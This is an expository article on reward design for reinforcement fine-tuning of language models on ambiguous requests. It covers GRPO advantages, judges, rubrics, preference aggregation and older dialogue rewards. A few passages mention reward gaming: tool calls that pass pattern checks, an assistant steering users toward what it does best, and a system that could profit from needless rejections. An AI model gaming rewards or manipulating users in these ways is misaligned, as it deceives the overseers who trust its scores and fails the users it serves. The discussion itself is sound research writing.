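# Defining reward for ambiguous tasks in reinforcement fine-tuning

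## How reinforcement fine-tuning uses a reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from a program, a person or another model. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluently, usually to improve it at one kind of work, such as solving equations or assigning medical codes. In supervised fine-tuning, the more common alternative, the model imitates written answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning does not need written answers, but it needs a way to give any output a numerical score, called the reward.

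A reward is easy to compute for an arithmetic problem but harder for a request such as "help me write something for my sister's wedding." The request doesn't specify the length, the tone or any details about the sister, and two readers who knew all of that might still disagree about which speech was better. A task is ambiguous if it fits several goals or if its result has no agreed standard of quality. Some researchers have responded by computing part of the reward from the conversation, using its length, how engaging it was and how much information the model's questions drew out. How well such scores can replace a measure of success depends partly on how training uses the reward.

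### One training step

OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the procedure. The model writes several replies to a prompt from a dataset, and the replies differ because the model picks each word with some randomness. A grader, the program or model that computes the reward, scores each reply. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with the next prompt. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, lets customers set the number of replies per prompt from 1 to 32, according to *RFT*, a documentation page for its SageMaker service.

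In this step, the model learns only from its own replies, so it can only move towards the best of them. This is why OpenAI warns that a model with a success rate of zero on a task will not improve. Similarly, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning if the rewards are consistently zero.

Bedrock updates the model with an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As the name suggests, it compares replies within a group, the group being all the replies to one prompt. Each reply with reward *r* receives an "advantage":

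*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose four replies earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two exert no push of their own.

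If all four replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is why OpenAI advises against tasks on which the model already scores at the very bottom or top of the scale.

When a reward has several parts, the formula can also let a minor term dominate the update wherever the main term doesn't vary, which matters a good deal for ambiguous tasks. Suppose a reward adds a task score to a small penalty for length, and all four replies fail the task and lose 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 points for length. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, nearly as large as in the first example, so the model learns only brevity from that prompt. Some variants of GRPO drop the division, so small differences in reward produce small advantages.

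Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict how much reward the model will get from a given position in the text. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus the predicted reward. GRPO uses the group average in place of this prediction, so it doesn't need a second network.

Both algorithms usually limit how much one update can change the model, which is called clipping. With a limit of 0.2, making a word in a good reply more than 1.2 times as likely brings no extra credit in that update. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before training, and AWS lets customers set the penalty's weight between 0 and 0.1. The penalty is useful because a reward covers only some of the qualities that make a reply good, and a model that drifts freely can lose the other qualities.

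Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) updates the weights using pairs of replies to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The update doesn't use the reward as a number, so in standard DPO a pair scored 0.9 and 0.3 carries the same label as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8. This loses the size of the gap between the scores, but it also means that a badly scaled reward does less damage. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used both PPO and DPO to train an assistant that works with the user over several turns. For DPO, it scored alternative replies at each turn, ranked them and paired higher-ranked with lower-ranked ones. It ran DPO offline, on conversations generated beforehand, and online, where the model being trained took part in new simulated conversations and the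 resulting scores kept adjusting the preferences.

### Checkable and judged rewards

These algorithms work with any score, so what the model learns depends on where the score comes from. The simplest source is a known answer. One of AWS's sample records contains a school math problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The record stores the answer, 72, and a short program compares it with the model's answer. For code, developers use unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check what it returns. When a program can check the model's output, AWS and many researchers call the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

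Such a reward takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it measures only what the check tests. Microsoft (2026), in a post about its fine-tuning service, warns of models that call the wrong software tool in a form that still passes the pattern check. This is reward gaming, often called reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

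For a long time, developers relied on people to judge results that no program could check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a separate reward model to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual formulation, equal scores mean a person is equally likely to prefer either reply, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply. Once trained, the reward model can score new replies without human input. Wu and colleagues object that this method mostly rewards the immediate reply, which gives the model being trained less incentive to ask a clarifying question whose benefit comes later in the conversation.

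A newer practice uses an LLM judge instead of collecting preferences. The judge is a large language model prompted to score text against written criteria, such as accuracy or helpfulness. It can score qualities that no simple program can measure, but how closely its scores match human opinion varies and needs separate testing. AWS recommends judges for criteria such as helpfulness, safety and tone, as long as the customer can describe a good reply in words.

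A task can need a model to judge its answers without being ambiguous. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers customers' security questions for a fictional company, Copernicus. Each answer has a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string check compares the verdict with the correct one, GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of the two. One question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The company's policy mentions encryption of stored data but not of data in transit, so an explanation that calls for a review scores 1, while one that claims both are encrypted scores 0.5.

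No string check could grade those explanations, because a correct one can take many forms. But the judge is given the policy and a reference answer, and careful readers of the policy would mostly agree with its grades. The wedding speech has neither a policy nor a reference answer. A judge will still return a score, which will reflect the criteria in its prompt and any preferences the judging model picked up in training. Even AWS's format for judged rewards requires a reference judgment, which somebody has to supply.

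Judges do better with more detailed instructions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a rubric for each prompt, listing what a good answer should contain, and turned the judge's assessments into a reward. Compared with the popular method of asking a judge for a direct rating on a fixed scale, their best variant achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of replies in medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics also brought smaller judges closer to the intended standard and made results depend less on the judge's size. These gains are useful for work that no program can check, but they come from medicine and science, where an expert can say what a good answer contains before seeing one. When a user's goal is still unknown, whoever writes the rubric would first have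 to guess it.

Developers can also combine sources of reward. Microsoft suggests using a string match to check the answer and a model grader to score the quality of the reasoning. PPP, a method for training assistants, does this for conversations by including the user's effort and preferences in the reward.

### What providers advise, and what they still offer

Of the companies that sell reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI has given customers the strictest guidance on which tasks suit it. Its guide lists as a requirement that expert graders agree on the ideal output. It suggests testing this by having qualified experts work independently, with only the instructions and information that the model gets, and checking whether they reach the same answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* calls a task "too fuzzy" if two careful people often disagree on it. The remedy is to rewrite the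 prompt, add context or split the task until the experts agree.

That advice is sensible for a company that writes its own training prompts, but it helps much less with an assistant for the public, where users write the vague requests. If the developer rewrites every vague request before training, the assistant gets no practice in handling them.

Microsoft recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for outputs that a grader can clearly evaluate, and prefers fixed checks to model graders. It describes the training as "not a fit for style or tone", yet the same post suggests using a model grader to check adherence to a tone. OpenAI's guide is similarly unclear, since it lists style among the objectives the training can serve. Both companies probably mean that a tone defined in a rubric is acceptable and a matter of taste is not, but neither explains the distinction clearly.

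On its SageMaker page, AWS asks for a description of good output but doesn't require experts to agree. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) advertises ready-made templates for subjective tasks, such as conversational quality. Expert agreement is therefore one provider's condition for good results, not a rule shared across the industry.

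OpenAI, the provider with that condition, is also phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, the company closed its fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and the company has scheduled that model for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

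Other companies still offer the service, and some have expanded it. In June 2026 Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 by invitation. AWS has moved towards open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several models from the Chinese developer Qwen. Together AI, a cloud company, announced a service in *Together Post-Training* that lets customers write the training loop themselves. The data company Snowflake has opened a public preview of its own service, and its *Cortex Training* lists speed and cost alongside issue resolution as outcomes to train for. Customers of these services decide what counts as success, including whether to reward a conversation for costing less.

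### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Wu and colleagues divide the reward for a conversation into an extrinsic part, which depends on the user's goal, and an intrinsic part, which does not. An intrinsic interaction reward is a score computed from the conversation itself that does not measure whether the user reached the goal. For example, a program can count the words in a transcript, or a judge can rate how engaging it was, without a record of what the user wanted. The word "intrinsic" is a little misleading, because the score comes from outside the model.

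Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" has long referred to curiosity. A program learning to play a video game may make thousands of moves without scoring a point, so researchers give it a bonus for reaching situations that it predicts badly. The bonus encourages exploration and shrinks as the program's predictions improve. A well-known weakness is that a program can keep collecting the bonus by staying in front of a screen of random static, which never becomes predictable.

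More recently, researchers training models to reason have used the word for rewards based on a model's confidence in its own answer. One version rewards the model for assigning high probability to what it wrote. Another takes many attempts at a problem and rewards those that give the most common answer. If 11 of 16 attempts arrive at 72, those 11 earn the reward without any check that 72 is correct. If the model makes the same mistake often enough, this method rewards the wrong answer.

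Unlike curiosity bonuses and confidence rewards, an interaction reward requires a user, and training takes far more conversations than people could practically supply. Developers therefore use a user simulator, a language model prompted to play the user. In CollabLLM, the simulator receives a goal that the assistant cannot see and writes the user's next messages in the style of the earlier ones. Language models can fill every role in this process. In the CollabLLM experiments, the assistant was a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the finished conversations for interactivity.

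## Why success on an ambiguous task is hard to specify

In CollabLLM's simulated conversations, the user simulator has a written goal, so a program or a judge can compare the finished work with it. A real user who asks for "something for my sister's wedding" leaves no such record. A developer who wants to reward success on requests like this faces five separate obstacles:

- The user has a goal but has not stated it.
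- The user has not worked out a goal yet.
- People who share a goal disagree about which result is better.
- The value of a reply appears only later in the conversation.
- A reference answer, if there is one, is only one of many good answers.

### Hidden goals

*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) reports interviews with specialist librarians about how they find out what a client wants. One librarian recalled a man who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether he meant the spring terminals in jacks and plugs, then whether he meant soldered ones, before learning that he meant the wrapped type. The man knew which type he meant from the start, but nobody could have graded an answer from his request alone because it didn't specify the type.

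Suppose 100 people send an assistant the message "Write something about my grandmother's life." Forty want an essay, 35 want a speech and 25 want a poem. A fixed success test takes only the message and the reply as input, so it gives a reply the same verdict whoever sent the message. The test is right for a user if it passes the form that user wants and fails the other two. A test that passes only essays is therefore wrong for 60 users, one that passes only speeches is wrong for 65, and one that passes only poems is wrong for 75. A test that passes all three forms is wrong for everyone, because it passes two forms each user doesn't want. Any fixed test is wrong for at least 60% of users.

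If users graded the responses themselves, the scores would be accurate, but the model still wouldn't learn to give each user the right form. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the right form and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always writes essays scores 0.40 on average, while one that picks a form at random scores 0.33. No mixture of forms beats 0.40, so training pushes the model towards writing only essays. It then fails 60 of every 100 users because it can't tell which form each one wants.

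### How preference training combines different goals

Developers who learn a reward from people's choices between replies don't write a success test, but they still have to combine the preferences of users who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as an unstated goal or an annotator's income or mood.

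They proved that the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, a rule borrowed from the theory of voting. The Borda count of a reply *a* is

*BC*(*a*) = the average of *p*(*a*, *b*) over the other replies *b*

where *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a person drawn at random prefers *a* to *b*. (Their definition also compares *a* with itself, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

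Suppose first that each of the 100 users cares only about getting the form they want and tosses a coin between the other two. An essay then beats a speech in 52.5% of comparisons, because the 40 users who want an essay choose it, and so do half of the 25 who want a poem. It beats a poem in 57.5%, so its Borda count is 0.55. Now suppose that users do have second choices. Those who want an essay or a poem would settle for a speech, and those who want a speech prefer a poem to an essay.

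| Form | Users who want it | Borda count, no second choices | Borda count, with second choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 40% | 0.550 | 0.400 |
| Speech | 35% | 0.513 | 0.675 |
| Poem | 25% | 0.438 | 0.425 |

The essay ranks first when only first choices count and last when second choices count too, although the same 40 users want it in both cases. If the reward includes second choices, a model trained on it would learn to write speeches, which 65 of the 100 users did not want most.

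People can also exploit the rule. In the earlier case without second choices, the essay narrowly wins. But if the users who want a speech picked the poem in four out of five comparisons between an essay and a poem, despite having no real preference between the two, the essay's count would fall to about 0.498 and the speech would win. Annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

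A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a person prefers one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 units, but users prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard method does recover it in favourable cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply. Differences in users' goals don't act like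 this noise, because they make some replies much better for some users and much worse for others.

Their proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. When the researchers scored each reply by the low end of its predicted range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. Using the low end works here because a refusal is an acceptable answer to a harmful prompt. For the grandmother request, a wide range of scores would show the developer that users want different things,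 but not which user was asking.

### Goals the user has not formed

The man who wanted contact terminals could have explained himself at the start. Many of the librarians' clients could not. Taylor describes four levels of need:

1. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words.
2. The conscious need is a rambling mental description of the problem.
3. The formalized need is a clear statement of the question.
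4. The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, trimmed to fit what they think its files can deliver.

The librarian usually hears the last of these and has to work back to the earlier ones. One librarian described an engineer who stops by with three references on a subject and asks whether there are any more. Answering can become a major project, because the engineer doesn't know how much material exists. Taylor concludes that an inquiry is "open-ended, negotiable, and dynamic", and that the kind of answer a person will accept often changes along the way.

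A goal that develops during the conversation makes it harder to define a reward than a hidden goal does. With a hidden goal, a developer could, in principle, ask each of the 100 users which form they wanted and store the answers. But at the start, the engineer would have answered "a few more references", and a test based on that answer would have failed the larger search he turned out to need. A test written at the end would accept the larger search, but by then the librarian's suggestions would have helped shape the goal. An assistant could score well on such a test by talking the user into whatever the assistant does best.

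Taylor's four levels draw on earlier work. His evidence comes from interviews, and he notes that no quantitative data on the process existed. But he chose librarians whose clients were highly motivated and had an idea of what answer they would accept. If those clients had to negotiate their questions, people who type a line into a chatbot probably need to at least as often.

### Disagreement about quality

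Even when the goal is clear, people can disagree about how well a reply meets it. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply went through the considerations in 356 words, and another said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Annotators understood the question the same way but still disagreed about the replies.

Developers often treat such splits as mistakes, but only some are. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates "noise", such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from "signal", which arises when a task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can remove noise, but removing signal would discard information about what people want. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement into the data, the task design and the annotators.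 Ambiguous wording is part of the data, while personal taste comes from the annotators, but the two interact because people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence differently.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common these causes are in two datasets built mainly from real users' requests. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers put them back. They set aside pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or called a tie. Annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

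They then classified the causes. The table gives the main ones as a share of the disagreements. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
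| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

A request is underspecified when both replies address valid but different readings of it. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply described itself as reliable database software, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Such requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements, or roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. These shares are rough because three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples.

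The shares are also a poor measure of how often requests are vague, because annotators may never notice a second reading if both replies assume the same one. The figure is much higher in AmbigQA, a dataset of short factual questions from Google searches, where annotators looked for alternative readings. They marked about 56% of the questions as ambiguous.

Length, format and taste together account for more disagreement than underspecified requests do. Clarifying the goal would therefore leave many disagreements unresolved, although a user could settle some by saying how long the answer should be.

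The outputs of reward models and judges tend not to show these disputes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave the two replies scores that were about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. An LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of the agreed ones. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores were only slightly better at identifying disputed pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2 and 0.62 on MultiPref, while the standard models scored slightly below 0.5.

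### Replies whose value appears later

If the assistant answers the grandmother request by asking "Will someone read this aloud?", it has produced no essay, speech or poem. A grader who reads only that reply has little reason to score it highly. The question is useful only if the user answers it and the assistant then writes something better.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that assistants often guess what users mean because of how annotators judge replies. Annotators usually compare single replies, which may lead them to prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question that leaves the work undone. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 and Gemini each answered a question about football by assuming one meaning of the word, although different users meant different sports. Zhang, Knox and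 Choi did not measure how human annotators choose between guesses and clarifying questions.

Their alternative is to score a clarifying question by the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected. Each factual question has several correct answers, one for each reading, and each simulated user expects a different one. The user replies to the assistant's clarifying question, and the assistant then gives its final answer. If a direct answer does equally well, the method prefers it, which discourages needless questions.

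The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA and three small open-weight models. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of expected answers the model gave with the share of its answers that were expected. One group of models trained on questions that an ordinary reward model had ranked from their text alone, while the other trained on questions ranked by their outcomes.

| Training method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
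|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks; questions ranked on their own | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks; questions ranked by their outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by outcomes added 4 to 6 points for every model. This shows that the later turn helps to identify useful questions, but not that single-turn ratings favour guessing. Part of the gain from asking may come from the simulation. With Llama 3, the best questioning model beat the direct one by 12.5 points on ambiguous questions and by 11.7 on unambiguous ones, which needed no clarification. The simulated users knew the expected answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, the remaining replies may have included hints that a real user could not give.

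Tests of LLM judges give more direct evidence of a bias against asking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a judge score replies to underspecified prompts from 1 to 10. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, and replies that covered several possible readings averaged 8.48. They also searched the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and found six cases in which one model asked the user to clarify an underspecified prompt. The model that asked lost five of them. Six cases are very few, and the scoring test compared asking with covering several readings, rather than with guessing one. Still, the results suggest that a model trained on these judges' scores would learn to answer immediately, even when a question would serve the user better.

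### One reference among many good answers

A developer may have an example of a successful result, such as an essay that an earlier user was happy with. It is easy to compare new replies with this example, but a reply can differ from it and be just as good. One user in MultiPref asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One reply begins "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays" and another "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing". Both are fair attempts, yet these lines share only the words "in", "where" and "the". If the first were the reference, a program that counted shared phrases would give the second a very low score.

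Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* notes that older reference-based measures, such as BLEU, often correlate poorly with human preferences. CollabLLM still uses BLEU to compare a finished document with a single reference article. An LLM judge does better because it can recognise when two differently worded answers make the same point. It has more trouble when a good answer makes a different point from the reference, because the reference then doesn't help it assess the answer.

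### Why a longer specification does not solve the problem

A developer might respond to these obstacles by adding conditions to the reward, such as passing poems when the user wants a poem and failing jokes when the poem is for a funeral. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward with a contract to explain why such a list never ends. A complete contract would state what an agent earns for every action in every possible situation, but economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

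Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and most of them apply to rewards. The drafters cannot think of every situation, and covering those they can takes time and money. Some conditions are easy to write but impossible for a court to verify. "Pass the poem if the user wanted a poem" is a similar condition, because the grader cannot check what the user wanted. Sometimes the parties also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to learn more and renegotiate. A user who has not formed a goal is in that position, but a reward fixed before the conversation cannot be renegotiated.

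Contracts between people work even when they are incomplete because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around it, knowing they could be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot would need some way to consult outside norms, as the worker does.

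Today's LLM judges may supply some of those norms, because their training text contains many examples of them. A judge doesn't need an explicit rule to mark down a wedding speech that humiliates the bride. But even a judge that applied every shared norm correctly could not tell which of the 100 users wanted a poem, because that goal is private and hidden from the judge.

The comparison with contracts also shows the risk of rewarding what is easy to measure. Schools that pay teachers by test scores encourage them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists have shown that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be better to reduce or remove the reward for the measurable part. A developer who can count the words in a conversation but can't measure whether it helped faces the same choice.

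### Writing success down anyway

The main counterargument is that developers need only a partial specification, good enough to tell better replies from worse ones. Recent methods have produced real gains with such specifications.

#### Checklists

The checklists in *Rubrics as Rewards* usually have 7 to 20 items. In the version that adds up the items separately, the reward is

*r* = (sum of the weights of the items the reply meets) / (sum of all the weights)

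An essential checklist item has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a specified pitfall earns 0.8. A checklist for a wedding speech might include lasting under three minutes (essential), telling a story about the sister (important), ending with a toast (optional) and not mentioning former partners (pitfall). A speech that does everything except end with a toast earns 2.5 out of 2.8, or about 0.89. In the other version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this version worked better, probably because the judge can weigh the items to suit the prompt.

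A checklist removes the need for a single reference answer, since very different speeches can meet the same items. It also reduces disagreement among judges because they all look for the same things, although users may still disagree with the checklist.

Results in the first version of the paper suggest that most of the method's gains on HealthBench, up to 31% in the later version, came from knowing what a good answer to each question contained. The best checklist method scored 0.319 on a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, 28% higher than the 0.249 for direct ratings. But a judge that compared each reply with a reference answer, without any checklist, scored 0.316. A generic checklist, the same for every prompt, scored 0.247, no better than direct ratings. The successful checklists were themselves based on reference answers, which a language model had turned into lists of criteria. When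 the goal is hidden or unformed, nobody knows what a good answer should contain.

A checklist could give the model some credit for asking a clarifying question, but its author would still have to decide in advance when asking is worth the user's time. Unless the checklist also distinguished useful questions from pointless ones, it would reward both equally.

#### Rewriting the request

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of a checklist depends on the request. "Explain machine learning" has too many valid answers for a checklist to cover, so the checklist's writer has to use vague criteria, which judges apply inconsistently. The researchers measured how open each request was by how much four sampled replies differed. Judges' grades conflicted 12.1% of the time on the least open quarter of requests and 17.6% on the most open quarter. The trend is statistically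 significant, but the correlation is weak, at about 0.10.

Making a request more specific can also go wrong. One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite changed the question to one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, which the user had never mentioned. Every sampled reply failed all six items on the resulting checklist, so the replies all scored the same and the model had nothing to learn from.

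*QUBRIC* therefore takes answers from several stronger models and extracts the key points that a good answer should contain. It then builds a detailed scenario whose correct answer depends on one or two of those points. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports medicine consultant has to interpret an Olympic powerlifter's reading of 1,450 ng/dL. Another model writes the checklist by comparing a strong reply with one from the model in training and noting what the weaker reply lacks. In the powerlifter case, 10 of the 13 checklist items separated good replies from bad ones. The method keeps only requests that the model in training already passes 20% to 50% of the time, so that it has something to learn.

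Rewriting the requests made training more effective. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares replies in pairs, the model scored 71.0 before reinforcement fine-tuning. Training with checklists for the original requests lowered the score to 68.6, while training with QUBRIC's rewritten requests raised it to 76.5. On creative writing, the corresponding scores were 51.6, 51.2 and 58.9. Improving only the wording of the requests gave 67.1 on the hard prompts, so the gain came from narrowing the requests.

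This is good evidence that narrower requests make better training material, and the result on creative writing suggests that the benefit extends to fairly open tasks. But *QUBRIC* avoids the problem of the hidden goal by replacing the request with one whose goal is known. The man who asked about testosterone may have been worried about his own blood test, and a case about a powerlifter doesn't help determine whether he was. As with OpenAI's advice to rewrite fuzzy tasks, the assistant gets no practice at working out what a vague request means. The method also doesn't help a user whose goal is still forming, and it grades a single reply, so it gives no credit for what happens later in the conversation.

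#### Comparison with ranked answers

For some tasks, even a good checklist doesn't fully define success. A joke can meet every item and still not be funny. *Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) replaces absolute scores with comparisons. Before training, the developers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. During training, a judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. An answer that beats five of eight references receives a reward of 0.625.

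Because the references stay the same throughout training, an occasional mistake by the judge changes the score only slightly. The method beat existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two different models, and in blind comparisons, people also preferred its results.

This method removes one of the five obstacles, the reliance on a single reference, because a new answer can win without resembling any of the references. It also makes scores for subjective work steadier, which helps with disagreement caused by noise. Differences in taste remain, since users may not share the judge's preferences or those behind the ranking. The method also requires the task to be known. For the grandmother request, the developers would have to rank essays, speeches and poems against one another before training, and at least 60 of the 100 users would have wanted a different form from whichever one was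 ranked first.

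## Rewards for dialogue systems before large language models

The idea of scoring a conversation as well as its result is older than large language models. In the 1990s, researchers built telephone systems that looked up train times or read out email, and they needed a way to weigh a system's accuracy against the caller's time and trouble. These tasks were much narrower than the grandmother request. In tests, the researchers also knew exactly what each caller wanted, because they had told the caller what to ask for.

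### PARADISE

Suppose a caller asks for a train from Torino to Milano and the system hears "Trento". A cautious system asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano. A faster one asks what time the caller wants to leave Trento, so the caller has to notice and correct the mistake. Danieli and Gerbino compared two systems like these and found that the cautious one succeeded more often but had conversations about twice as long. They had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

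In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed using callers' satisfaction to decide. Their formula for a conversation is

performance = *α* · N(*κ*) − Σ *wᵢ* · N(*cᵢ*)

where *κ* measures task success, each *cᵢ* is a cost, such as the number of utterances or corrections, and *α* and the *wᵢ* are weights. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards.

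To measure success, the researchers give each caller a scenario and keep a key with the correct details, such as Torino, Milano, evening and 8 p.m. They then compare the details exchanged in the calls with the keys:

*κ* = (*P*(*A*) − *P*(*E*)) / (1 − *P*(*E*))

*P*(*A*) is the share of details that match and *P*(*E*) is the share that would match by chance. If 79.5% match and 7.9% would match by chance, *κ* is about 0.78. Correcting for chance allows easy tasks to be compared with hard ones. But Walker and colleagues acknowledge that *κ* counts all correct answers as equally good, so a system gets no extra credit for suggesting an express train instead of a slow one.

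Callers fill in a satisfaction survey, and PARADISE uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict their ratings from task success and dialogue costs. The formula can then score new calls without a survey. CollabLLM's reward similarly combines task success and interactivity with a penalty for token use, but PARADISE derives its weights from users' ratings.

The 1997 paper demonstrated the method on invented data. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, fitted the formula to real calls and used it as a reward. In her experiment, 73 people each made three calls to ELVIS, a system that read out email, for a total of 219 calls. The fitted formula was

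performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

The formula predicts caller satisfaction from four measures, which together explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction. Completion is whether the caller believed the task was done, which had predicted satisfaction better than actual success in some earlier work. Recognition is how well the system understood the caller. The other two measures are the rates of interruptions and rejections, where a rejection is a turn in which the system says it didn't understand. Recognition mattered about twice as much as completion, and the final formula doesn't include call length.

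The positive weight on rejections is surprising. Callers may have preferred hearing "I didn't understand you" to having the system act on a mistake, but they probably didn't enjoy the rejections themselves. A system that could choose when to reject might raise its reward by rejecting callers it had understood. ELVIS couldn't do this because Walker kept its rejection behaviour fixed.

During the 219 calls, ELVIS chose at random between asking for one detail at a time and letting the caller direct the conversation, and between several ways of summarising and reading messages. Reinforcement learning then selected the choices that led to the highest performance scores. The trained system asked for one detail at a time. When six new people tested it in 18 calls, average satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, although the average call grew from 312 to 369 seconds.

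This is a small early success for a reward that combines the task with the conversation. The increase was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and it was measured against a system that made random choices. ELVIS had already averaged 28.9 in the training calls where it asked for one detail at a time. Much of the increase may therefore have come from no longer letting callers lead.

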